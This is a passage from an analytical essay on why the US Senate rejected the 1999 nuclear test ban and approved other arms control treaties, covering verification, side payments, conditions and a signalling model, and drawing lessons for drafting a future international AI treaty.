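Supporters had committed themselves too. Dorgan, Biden and Richard Durbin all argued for ratification on 30 September. Arlen Specter, a Republican, had pressed the Senate to act and later voted yes. In their letter to Helms, the Democrats asked only for a vote, but 44 of the 45 later voted for the treaty. The hearings and the debate probably changed few minds on either side.

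### Why 62 senators couldn't stop the vote

By 5 October, Lott and Daschle were discussing a delay of the vote and Biden was predicting defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Leaders Beat Retreat, Hobble Nuclear Test Ban Bill* (1999). Republicans wanted Clinton to request the delay himself and to promise not to revive the treaty while he was in office. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Willing to Delay Vote on Test Ban Treaty* reported that the White House at first dismissed the demand for a promise.

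On 6 October Clinton gathered generals and Nobel laureates to endorse the treaty. He began his *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1999) by thanking John Glenn, the former senator whose doubts about monitoring had hurt SALT II. Two days later he asked for a delay "because we don't have the votes" and indicated he could wait until after the 2000 election. The Los Angeles Times judged in *Clinton Seeks Delay in Vote on Test-Ban Treaty Ahead of Sure Defeat* (1999) that he had essentially met both Republican conditions for a delay.

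On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, wrote to the two Senate leaders, Lott and Daschle, in favour of putting off the treaty until the next Congress, which would begin in 2001. The signatories included Warner and Richard Lugar, who opposed the treaty, and Biden and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who supported it (*Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay*, Congressional Record, 1999). But they promised only to support Lott and Daschle if the two jointly sought a delay.

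Senate leaders couldn't agree on terms for postponing the vote. Daschle offered to leave the treaty alone until 2001 unless something extraordinary happened, but conservatives wouldn't accept the exception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, cancelling the 1 October agreement to hold the vote required the consent of all 100 senators, so a few determined opponents could insist on it going ahead.

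Helms wanted the Senate to reject the treaty outright. He argued that otherwise the American signature would keep binding the country under international law, and the next president would inherit Clinton's policy. Daschle replied that only the president could end a signatory's obligations. Daschle had the better legal argument, and after the vote the Clinton administration told foreign governments that it would continue to meet those obligations.

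The Senate had one more chance to avoid a vote on the treaty. Lott had interrupted the debate for a farm spending bill, so on 13 October he needed a majority to return to the treaty. The Congressional Record (1999) shows that his motion passed by 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The majority included all 24 Republicans who had signed the letter, and the motion would have failed if five of them had voted no.

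Robert Byrd, who had led the Senate when Carter shelved SALT II, asked for 15 minutes to speak before that motion, and Lott refused. Byrd voted "present" on the treaty.

### Could a country hide a small test?

Helms's main objection was that other countries could cheat. A country can muffle an underground test by setting it off inside a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Helms said this could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. An explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT would then look like one of about 14 tons, which is easy to confuse with a mining blast or a small earthquake. He expected little from inspections, because 30 governments would have to approve each one and the suspected country could close buildings to the inspectors.

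John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that the network would detect any test large enough to matter militarily. He added that the ban would lock in an American lead built on more than 1,000 tests. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, wrote to Helms on the day of the vote that he didn't know how anyone could be so sure small tests would stay insignificant.

In 1999 the treaty's monitoring network had almost no record for either side to cite. Cohen, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2021 post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the treaty's organisation had not certified any stations by then. By 2021 the network was 90 per cent complete and had detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton. But North Korea announced its tests, so detecting them is weaker evidence that the network would catch a country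 trying to hide one.

In 2002, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that even with a cavity, a country couldn't be confident of hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons. Its 2012 report, which Faust and Kvartalnov quote, found that Russia and China probably couldn't use small hidden tests to deploy new types of strategic weapon, but could use them to "partially validate design codes and modernize their arsenals".

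Kerry was therefore right about large tests, but Helms still has a point about very small ones. In 2020 the State Department reported that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, and it raised concerns about activity at China's test site. An American general had similarly accused Russia in 2019 without substantiating it. If the accusations are true, the cheating involved tests of the size that the monitoring network detects least reliably.

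### Would American warheads still work?

Opponents also worried about the reliability of America's own weapons. Six former defence secretaries, including James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, had written to Lott opposing the treaty, and Kyl opened his speech on 8 October with their letter, according to the Congressional Record. Warheads deteriorate with age, and earlier tests had revealed faults. A 1987 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory found that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed further testing to correct problems.

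The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was replacing tests with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. One opponent told the Senate that the programme wouldn't be fully operational until 2010 or later, and that the cost of one of its most important facilities had just risen by a third. The directors of the weapons laboratories also expressed doubts when they testified, and Faust and Kvartalnov consider their testimony fatal to the treaty. Biden replied that no other country had anything comparable to the programme, so the United States was best placed to give up testing.

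Warner had expected the trouble to appear ten to 15 years later, a period that ended in 2014. According to Cohen, the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command have certified the stockpile every year since 1997. The National Academy's 2002 report also found that the country could maintain its existing weapons without tests if it paid for the work. Some of the people who certify the stockpile also run the programme, which is a reason to treat their judgement with some caution, but presidents of both parties have accepted it.

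That record covers only existing designs. Helms thought the United States would need new kinds of warheads against new enemies, and he cited the laboratory directors' view that a new design would have to be tested. Better stewardship can't remove this objection, because preventing new designs is one of the treaty's purposes.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

Kyl complained that the treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. The United States reads the ban as "zero yield", meaning that even the smallest explosive chain reaction would violate it. Kyl feared that other governments would interpret the ban as permitting very small explosions.

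For its first two and a half years, the Clinton administration wanted the treaty to permit small nuclear tests. Helms told the Senate that as late as 1995 the Defense Department would support a ban only if it allowed tests with yields of up to 500 tons, and that the administration dropped this condition as a concession to countries without nuclear weapons. In Putnam's framework, Clinton chose terms that made the deal easier to reach abroad but that fewer senators would accept.

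The administration had decided early in the negotiations that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Stephen Ledogar, its chief negotiator, testified on 7 October 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had accepted zero yield. His answer was reasonable, but it left senators relying on the negotiating history for something the treaty could have stated.

Kyl's objection has held up fairly well. In 2009 a congressional commission led by former defence secretaries William Perry and Schlesinger recommended that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on a precise definition. In 2016 the five jointly declared that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose, but they again left "nuclear explosion" undefined. A definition might have narrowed the dispute over what Russia was doing in 2020, though it wouldn't have made a tiny explosion easier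 to detect. An AI agreement could run into the same trouble if each government decided for itself which kinds of computing counted as "training".

### Could the United States ever leave?

Kissinger thought the treaty's unlimited duration made its other problems worse. He wrote that the United States could in theory withdraw, but that governments hesitate to abandon a treaty with one partner and would hesitate even more with many. Helms pointed out that Carter had sought only a ten-year ban, which would have allowed tests of up to two kilotons. A permanent ban requires opponents to argue for leaving instead of requiring supporters to argue for renewal.

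Supporters could point to the supreme-interests clause and Clinton's sixth safeguard. They also had a diplomatic reason for a permanent ban. In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Faust and Kvartalnov argue that this agreement was implicitly conditional on the nuclear powers banning tests.

Since then, American presidents have been more willing to leave treaties than Kissinger expected. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which had more than 30 members, in 2020. The objection about duration now looks like the weakest of the four.

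### Procedure or content?

Daschle told the Senate that the Republicans had rushed the vote to embarrass Clinton. Helms replied that they were rejecting a bad treaty after ample debate, and the two men cited figures that measured different things.

| Treaty | Foreign Relations hearings, days (Daschle) | Floor debate, days (Daschle) | Floor debate, hours (Helms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
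| START I, 1992 | 19 | 5 | 9.5 |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| CTBT, 1999 | 1 | "a couple" | 22 scheduled |

The floor debate was long by recent standards, even though Lott expected it to use only 15 or 16 of the scheduled hours, but the committees did very little work on the treaty. Helms counted seven hearings across three committees, but his own committee held only one day of hearings, in the final week, too late to shape a compromise.

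Kyl's counts suggest that the October timetable didn't decide the result. If the firm opponents he counted were all Republicans, which is likely because no Democrat voted against the treaty, Clinton needed 22 of the other 31 Republicans in February. By September he still needed 22, but only 13 were left. Even if he won all 13, he would have had to use a month of hearings to win over nine senators who had already given Kyl a firm no.

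The treaty's text didn't change between February and September, so it can't fully explain why opposition grew. Kyl spent those months briefing his colleagues, while the treaty's supporters had no hearings where they could answer him. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that the White House had lobbied too little over the two years and hadn't taken Republican objections seriously enough. Some of the new opponents had probably leaned against the treaty all along, but the administration gave them little reason to reconsider.

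Party loyalty only partly explains the defeat. It was obvious in the vote on Lott's motion, and only four Republicans (John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Specter) voted for the treaty itself. But a Republican-led Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention for the same president two years earlier. Lugar and Warner opposed the test ban but tried to spare Clinton the defeat, which they probably would not have done if they had mainly wanted to humiliate him. After the vote, most Republican opponents still wanted the United States to refrain from testing, according to the International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). They objected more to a permanent commitment than to a pause in testing.

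The treaty probably lost more votes over its content than over the procedure. Doubts about verification and reliability gave Republicans a respectable case for voting no, and two years without hearings let Kyl make that case almost unopposed. The treaty was already short of votes, and the October procedure led to its formal rejection. Supporters of an AI treaty would be wise to count the votes themselves, as Kyl did, before they publicly demand a vote.

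Helms drew a different lesson. He said that if the administration had asked for the Senate's advice before signing, it would have known that a permanent zero-yield ban would fail, and it would have negotiated a treaty that could pass. The argument was convenient for Helms, who as chairman had refused to hold hearings, but early consultation would at least have shown Clinton how his concession on small tests might hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate.

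### Why there has been no second vote

On the night of the defeat, Clinton predicted that the treaty would prevail if it got "a fair and thorough hearing process", according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Senate held no further hearing on it for nearly 17 years. George W. Bush opposed ratification but continued the halt in testing. His State Department considered withdrawing the treaty from the Senate, until its lawyers advised that a president couldn't do so alone.

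The best opportunity to ratify the treaty came in 2009. Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", and for a time the Democrats had 60 seats, so he needed only seven Republican votes. But 41 Republican senators had signed a letter from Kyl in October 2007 objecting to a sentence in a defence bill that endorsed the treaty. Obama's administration turned first to New START. Rose Gottemoeller, who led those negotiations, later said that winning the Senate's consent to New START had used up more political capital than expected and left little for the test ban. By the time the administration returned to the test ban in earnest, the Republicans had 54 seats.

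In 2022 Faust and Kvartalnov counted 29 sitting Republican senators who had voted against the treaty or signed letters opposing it. Five more opponents would have been enough to block ratification. Monitoring data and annual certifications may remove a reason for voting no, but they don't give those senators much reason to reverse a public position. Popularity doesn't seem to help either. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 even though 70 per cent of Americans supported it and 13 per cent opposed it.

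The United States also gets much of what the treaty offers without ratifying it. It helps pay for the monitoring network and receives the data, and no signatory has openly tested a nuclear weapon since the treaty opened for signature. As with SALT II, governments have found it fairly easy to keep to a limit that matches what they were already doing. Ratification would still help bring on-site inspections into effect, and Faust and Kvartalnov argue that it would pressure the other holdouts. But a senator who votes yes can't be sure of either result, because both depend on other governments.

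The arrangement is less secure than it was. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. As of 2026, 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it. Of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but never ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. If the United States ratified the treaty, eight other states would still have to ratify it.

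## What did the treaties that passed do differently?

Clinton needed 22 Republican votes for the test ban and got four. Two and a half years earlier, he had needed the same number for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and got 29. American intelligence agencies had little confidence that they could detect cheating under that treaty either, so doubts about verification can't fully explain why it passed and the test ban failed.

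The table compares the chemical treaty with three others that passed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, scrapped American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START capped long-range nuclear weapons.

| Treaty and year of vote | Vote | Votes to spare | President's party | Verification | Main side payment | Main condition |
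|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | 80–19 | 14 | Democrat | National technical means only | Four safeguards for the military, including more underground tests | None that changed the treaty |
| INF, 1988 | 93–5 | 27 | Republican | Inspections, plus permanent monitors at one missile site in each country | None comparable | Later presidents can't reinterpret the treaty alone |
| Chemical Weapons, 1997 | 74–26 | 7 | Democrat | Inspections of military sites and private plants | Merging foreign policy agencies into the State Department | 28 in all, including a ban on sending samples abroad |
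| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 6 | Democrat | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | Reports to Congress if the modernisation money falls short |

Reagan, the only Republican president in the table, had the widest margin and paid the least for it.

### The treaties of 1963 and 1988

John F. Kennedy wanted to ban every kind of nuclear test. But the United States insisted on at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

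The Joint Chiefs of Staff still had doubts and made their support depend on four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better equipment for detecting Soviet tests. Kennedy agreed and confirmed the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders. Kreps and colleagues describe Henry Jackson, who later condemned SALT II, as a crucial endorser of this treaty. About three quarters of Republicans voted for it. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground.

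The INF Treaty was far more intrusive. It was the first disarmament agreement with routine on-site inspections, according to *Still Rudderless*, Amy Smithson's essay on the chemical treaty's first two years. At the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, the Americans installed a machine that X-rayed rail cars to check that no banned missile was leaving in a canister meant for a permitted one. In May 1988, Senate leaders postponed debate on the treaty until Moscow had settled a dispute about what inspectors could examine.

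The main dispute over the INF Treaty was about who decides what a treaty means. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would allow tests of space-based defences. Many senators believed that the Nixon administration had told the Senate the opposite in 1972. The Senate therefore added a condition to the INF Treaty, associated with Joe Biden, that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of the vote. A later president who wanted a different reading would need new approval. Reagan objected that a condition couldn't change the Constitution's division of powers, but he ratified the treaty. The Senate attached the same condition to its later arms control treaties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

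This condition makes testimony more valuable. If an official tells senators that an AI treaty's limit on "training" excludes a certain kind of computing, the senators can hold later presidents to that answer. But the answer doesn't bind the other government, so it wouldn't have settled Kyl's complaint that Russia might define a nuclear explosion differently.

Senators had also followed the INF talks as they happened. In 1985 the leaders of both parties set up an Arms Control Observer Group, whose members, including Nunn and Lugar, visited the negotiations in Geneva and received regular briefings. They didn't negotiate, but they could warn the administration early about terms that would lose votes. The group probably helped the INF Treaty pass, although a popular Republican president might have won Senate approval without it.

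Involving senators early doesn't guarantee their votes either. Kyl belonged to the successor group during the New START talks and went to Geneva in November 2009, but he voted against the treaty. Kreps and colleagues argue more generally that a senator whom the president consults early can't credibly promise not to ask for more after the signing.

### The bargain with Helms and Lott

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) should have been easy to ratify, because Republican administrations had negotiated it and the United States had committed itself in 1985 to destroying its own stockpile. George H. W. Bush's secretary of state signed it in January 1993. Clinton sent it to a Democratic Senate that November, then neglected it until Republicans won control a year later. Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, considers this inaction very damaging. He had chaired a coalition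 that promoted the treaty, so he was well informed but not impartial. The chairmen of the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees all opposed the treaty.

The Senate was due to vote on the treaty in September 1996, during the presidential campaign. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate and until recently the Senate's majority leader, wrote to Trent Lott that he had reservations. The treaty's supporters postponed the vote because they saw they might lose. Supporters of the test ban tried to postpone their vote in 1999 but failed.

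The next month, a 65th country ratified the treaty, which meant it would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Countries outside it would face economic penalties, and the United States would lose its place as an original member if it missed that date. The treaty's opponents disliked this pressure. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1997) called the deadline "artificial". He was right that the United States could have joined later, but the deadline gave both parties a reason to finish bargaining that they might otherwise have put off for another year.

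In February 1997 Biden sent Clinton a confidential memo advising him to offer Helms and Lott something in return. Since 1995 Helms had wanted to fold three independent foreign policy agencies, including the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, into the State Department. The administration had refused, but now it accepted a consolidation. Helms then let the treaty go to the floor, though he still voted against it. According to Parachini, the administration also agreed to submit other arms control measures that the Senate claimed a right to review.

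The concession turned out to be awkward because the disarmament agency's director, John Holum, had been the most senior official to champion the treaty consistently during Clinton's first term. Parachini noted at the time that the administration would have to fight for the test ban without an independent disarmament agency.

Lott needed something different because many of the Republicans he led opposed the treaty. Long negotiations over conditions let them state their objections and win changes, while he kept his own view private until the last day of debate. He then cited a letter in which Clinton promised to withdraw if the treaty spread chemical weapons, and he was the only member of the Republican leadership to vote yes.

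A week before the vote, opponents thought they had enough votes to defeat the treaty. Supporters counted 15 to 20 undecided Republicans. Then Dole appeared beside Clinton and endorsed the treaty, saying that the conditions had met his concerns, and Lott endorsed it soon after. Parachini credits the two endorsements with making a yes vote politically safe, which fits the timing. Retired commanders and the chemical industry had also campaigned for the treaty, so Dole and Lott were probably persuading senators who were already leaning toward yes.

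### The 28 conditions

In *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended approval with seven conditions and 11 declarations. By April 1997 the resolution had 33 conditions and was almost as long as the treaty. The White House and the Senate's negotiators had agreed on 28 of those conditions.

Many of the 28 conditions asked only for information. The U.S. Senate (1997) cited the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance and required at least four briefings a year, though it could have rejected the treaty on the same evidence. Other conditions required the president to keep American troops equipped against chemical attack, preserved the right to use riot control agents in certain operations, or protected American companies.

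One condition required Clinton to certify, before ratifying, that every member of the Australia Group, an informal association of countries that restrict exports of dangerous chemicals, had assured the United States at the highest level that it would keep its restrictions. He made the required certifications the day after the vote, which suggests his officials had collected the assurances in advance.

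The conditions on money were clumsier. They capped the regular American contribution at $25 million a year and withheld half of the dues in certain circumstances, although the treaty takes away the vote of a member that falls too far behind. The treaty makes an exception when the failure to pay is beyond the member's control, so the Senate added a condition declaring that Congress's actions are beyond the president's control. The Arms Control Association doubted that this would protect the American vote.

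Five other conditions would have kept the United States out, at least for a while. Among other things, they would have made it wait for Russia and several hostile states to join, and required the president to certify with high confidence that he could detect serious cheating. Given what the intelligence agencies had said, no president could honestly have certified this. The Congressional Record shows that, under the agreed procedure, the Senate first rejected the resolution by voice vote, then reconsidered it and adopted the 28 agreed conditions together. It struck out the other five in separate votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

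According to Parachini, the 28 conditions won votes because a senator who had hesitated in 1996 could vote yes in 1997 and point to improvements made in the meantime. Clinton gave up relatively little in return. In a statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), he promised to carry out the conditions but, like Reagan, denied that they could alter his constitutional authority. The test ban's timetable left doubtful Republicans with almost no improvements to claim as their own.

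Conditions were not the only difference between the treaties. Parachini warned in 1997 that the test ban lacked a recent history of Republican support, a firm deadline and industry backing. Conditions alone might not have saved it, but their absence surely hurt its chances.

### How the implementing law weakened inspections

The more damaging concessions came after ratification. The chemical treaty requires every member to make the ban binding on its own citizens and companies, so the United States needed implementing legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee added exemptions to the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The full Senate passed it unanimously in May 1997. Senators who disliked the exemptions let it through because they hoped to remove them when the House and Senate reconciled their versions.

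In October 1998 the House put the Senate's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, unchanged, into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed. Section 307 lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. Section 304 forbids sending samples to a laboratory abroad, repeating one of the Senate's 28 conditions. Title IV exempts certain low concentrations of chemicals and by-products from reporting and inspection. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress added the by-product exemption mainly to spare paper manufacturers, and that critics thought it was too broad.

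Section 307 conflicts most plainly with the treaty, which lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country and gives that country no right to refuse. The United States itself had proposed such inspections in 1984. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, had warned that other countries would copy any American exemption and use it against requests from American inspectors. It argued that the treaty already protected military and commercial secrets, and that the Pentagon and the industry had accepted those protections.

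The rules on search warrants are easier to defend. An owner may refuse inspectors entry for any reason, and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. The Constitution protects companies from unreasonable searches, so a treaty that covers private plants has to allow for that protection. But a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, which means showing probable cause, and another government's suspicion may not be enough. Inspectors of private data centres would face the same problem.

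The sampling rule does harm by limiting how far other countries can rely on an inspection in the United States, since they have to trust an American laboratory. The harm from section 307 is harder to show, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Section 307, which the U.S. Code lists as *National security exception* (1998), was still law in January 2026.

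Delay did more visible damage. Without the law, the government couldn't compel companies to report their chemicals, and it then spent months arguing over which agency would be in charge. In mid-1999 it still hadn't declared its industrial sites, which put it in breach of the treaty. Smithson, who relied partly on anonymous interviews, reports that Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the government declared those sites.

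Ratifying first had weakened the treaty's supporters, because they now needed a law urgently, while senators who wanted exemptions could wait. If the treaty and the law had come to a vote together, supporters could at least have made the exemptions part of the main bargain.

### The money behind New START

Obama expected New START to pass easily. It replaced the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which the Senate had approved with no votes against, and by some measures it required smaller cuts. He needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator voted.

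Republicans treated Kyl as their negotiator. Administration officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. They knew he wanted to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, so when Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised to spend $80 billion on modernisation over ten years. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. He also assured the Senate in a letter that the treaty wouldn't limit missile defence.

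Kyl refused anyway. The administration kept the offer open and turned to Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and to Republicans outside the Senate. James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, who had served the first President Bush, endorsed the treaty. So did former secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations. Thirteen Republicans voted yes on 22 December, and Kyl was among the 26 senators who voted no.

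Kreps and colleagues treat Corker as the endorser who replaced Kyl, which may be too simple. Corker had already voted for the treaty in the Foreign Relations Committee in September. He also had a local reason to support the bargain, because the modernisation plan included a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The state's other senator, Lamar Alexander, had said of Kyl that "when he talks, we listen", but then voted differently from him. The modernisation money may have won over some senators without Kyl or anyone else vouching for the treaty.

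The Senate wrote the bargain into its resolution, which required the president to report to Congress if funding fell below the plan. After Congress put general limits on spending, the administration requested several hundred million dollars less for the weapons programme for 2013 than it had planned. The treaty was already in force, so the senators who had voted for it had little to bargain with.

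### Why a hawk's word counts for more

Kreps and colleagues try to explain why Obama had to concede so much to the Senate for a treaty that resembled George W. Bush's. They argue that the president and a few specialist senators know whether the other country is likely to keep its promises. Most senators don't, so they look for someone who knows more and who would lose from a bad deal.

In their model, every politician weighs the cost of military effort against what it buys. The benefit to a politician is

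(1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + r)

where m is the share of resources that the country spends on its military, r is the rival's share, and g measures how much the politician cares about the contest with the rival. The first part falls as military spending rises. The second part grows with the country's share of total military effort, and it counts for more with a hawk, whose g is high.

Suppose that both countries spend 20 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 15 per cent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 20. These invented values for g give the following benefits:

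| Politician | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.45 | 1.025 | 1.075 | 1.043 |
| Undecided senator | 0.80 | 1.200 | 1.250 | 1.193 |
| Hawkish specialist | 1.25 | 1.425 | 1.475 | 1.386 |

The senator, the specialist and the dovish president all gain if the rival complies. If it cheats, the senator and the specialist lose, but the president still gains because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway. The senator therefore can't infer from his signature whether the treaty is safe. A president with the specialist's preferences would sign only a treaty that he expected the rival to keep, so his signature alone would reassure the senator, which is why Nixon could go to China.

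If the specialist endorses the dovish president's treaty, the senator can infer that it is safe. But the specialist may belong to the other party and enjoy seeing the president fail. If the president's defeat is worth 0.08 to the specialist, and the treaty is worth only 0.05 to him even when the rival complies, he will refuse to endorse it unless the president adds a concession worth at least 0.03. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession the ratification premium.

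In the model, a specialist's endorsement is still informative when the president has won it with a concession. If the specialist knew that the rival would cheat, he would demand a concession of about 0.12 to cover both the harm from the treaty and the pleasure he was giving up. The dovish president gains only about 0.02 from a treaty that the rival breaks, so he wouldn't concede that much. The undecided senator can therefore infer from a modest concession that the treaty is safe, but only if senators can see it. Kreps and colleagues also assume that the undecided senator gains nothing from the concession, although they say their main point doesn't depend on that. A senator who does gain might vote for an unsafe treaty if the concession were large enough, so a yes vote from a state that receives some of the money, as Tennessee did, is weaker evidence that the treaty is safe.

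In the model, a senator with a strong partisan motive behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with none. Greater polarisation therefore leads to larger payments, smaller cuts and more presidents who try to avoid the Senate altogether.

Kreps and colleagues expect the concession made for an endorsement to be military spending in an area that the treaty doesn't cover, since a favour unrelated to defence would look bad and undermine the claim that the package is safe. Helms doesn't fit this prediction, because he demanded a reorganisation of government departments in exchange for letting the chemical treaty reach the Senate floor. But he wasn't offering his endorsement, and the model doesn't include a committee chairman who can keep a treaty from a vote.

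More money for missiles or shipbuilding wouldn't affect a limit on AI training, but money for military AI might pay for the systems an AI agreement was meant to prevent, unless its limits also applied to the armed forces.

### Do the paired cases support the theory?

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. In 1972 Nixon won approval for the first SALT agreements by 88 votes to 2. His concessions included money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, and he backed Jackson's demand that any later treaty give the two sides equal numbers. But Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration had been determined to take the military steps anyway. Carter had to offer spending he didn't want, and still never got a vote on SALT II.

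The second pair, Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START, is a closer match. The Moscow Treaty took five months to negotiate and relied on inspections under an older agreement that was due to expire before the cuts were complete. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His attempt to strengthen verification failed by 50 votes to 45, and the Senate approved the treaty 95 to 0. New START had its own inspection system, but 26 senators voted against it. Michael McFaul, who worked on it in the White House, told Kreps that senators would have taken Bush's word but didn't trust Obama to have made the best deal.

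A simpler explanation also fits this pattern. Democratic senators usually favour arms control, and Republican senators usually support a Republican president, so a Republican president's treaty has votes from both parties even without endorsements. Kreps and colleagues concede that partisanship and real hawkishness are hard to tell apart. Circumstances also changed. Relations with Moscow were improving in 1972 and warm in 2002, but Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. Kreps and colleagues also measure hawkishness by senators' general voting records, which place Nunn slightly to the dovish side of the senator whose vote would have decided SALT II. He is therefore not a clear example of the theory, though he may have been a hawk on defence alone.

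Two treaties outside the pairs suggest that a treaty's history matters, as well as the president's reputation. In 1996, Clinton won a Republican Senate's approval for START II, which Bush had signed, by 87 votes to 4. A Democratic Senate had approved the Open Skies Treaty for him in 1993 without opposition.

Survey experiments offer a cleaner test because researchers can vary the president and keep everything else the same. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to judge hypothetical presidents who tried to reconcile with a rival country. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Jordan Brooks and Stephen Brooks are more sceptical. In *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* they found that Americans' stereotypes of the two parties are weaker in foreign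 policy than in domestic policy.

These experiments support the first step of the argument, that people trust a hawk who makes peace. They don't test whether a senator trusts a colleague who endorsed a treaty in exchange for concessions from the president. Voters may also matter less to ratification than senators do. Shortly before the New START vote, the Pew Research Center found majority support for the treaty, but 83 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

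### Why the record looks better than it is

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945, not including the chemical weapons treaty. The Senate approved 13, rejected the test ban and never voted on SALT II. This approval rate of almost 90 per cent is a poor guide to a new treaty's chances, because presidents choose which treaties to sign and when to press for a vote.

Some treaties passed only after a long wait. The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty by 98 votes to 0 in 1990, 16 years after Nixon signed it and after negotiators had added new verification rules. It would probably have rejected the chemical weapons treaty if supporters had gone ahead with a vote in September 1996. Negotiators dropped other proposals before they reached the Senate, as Kennedy's negotiators did with a ban on underground tests. We can't tell from the record how many proposals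 were dropped this way.

The effect of side payments is hard to judge for a similar reason. Presidents offer the most when they are short of votes, so the treaties with the largest payments tend to pass narrowly. New START had the largest payment in the table and the smallest margin, but the payment may still have helped. The treaty might have passed with less money, or failed without the last $4 billion, and we can't tell which.

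## How should the text be written so that a legislature can approve it?

After signing a treaty, a president can still offer money or accept conditions, but the wording is hard to change. In 1995, Clinton's negotiators could have tried to define a nuclear explosion, but by 1999, when Kyl complained about the missing definition, it was too late to add one.

Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, show the choices involved in drafting an AI treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would create a worldwide agency with a 15-member council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,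 2025) uses much of the same text for a coalition run jointly by the United States and China. Both drafts present their numbers as guesses, and MIRI adds that "we are not well-versed in international law". Both are still detailed enough that a senator could object to specific provisions.

### Definitions and compute thresholds

Both drafts ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the rules an inspector could enforce depend on amounts of computing, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

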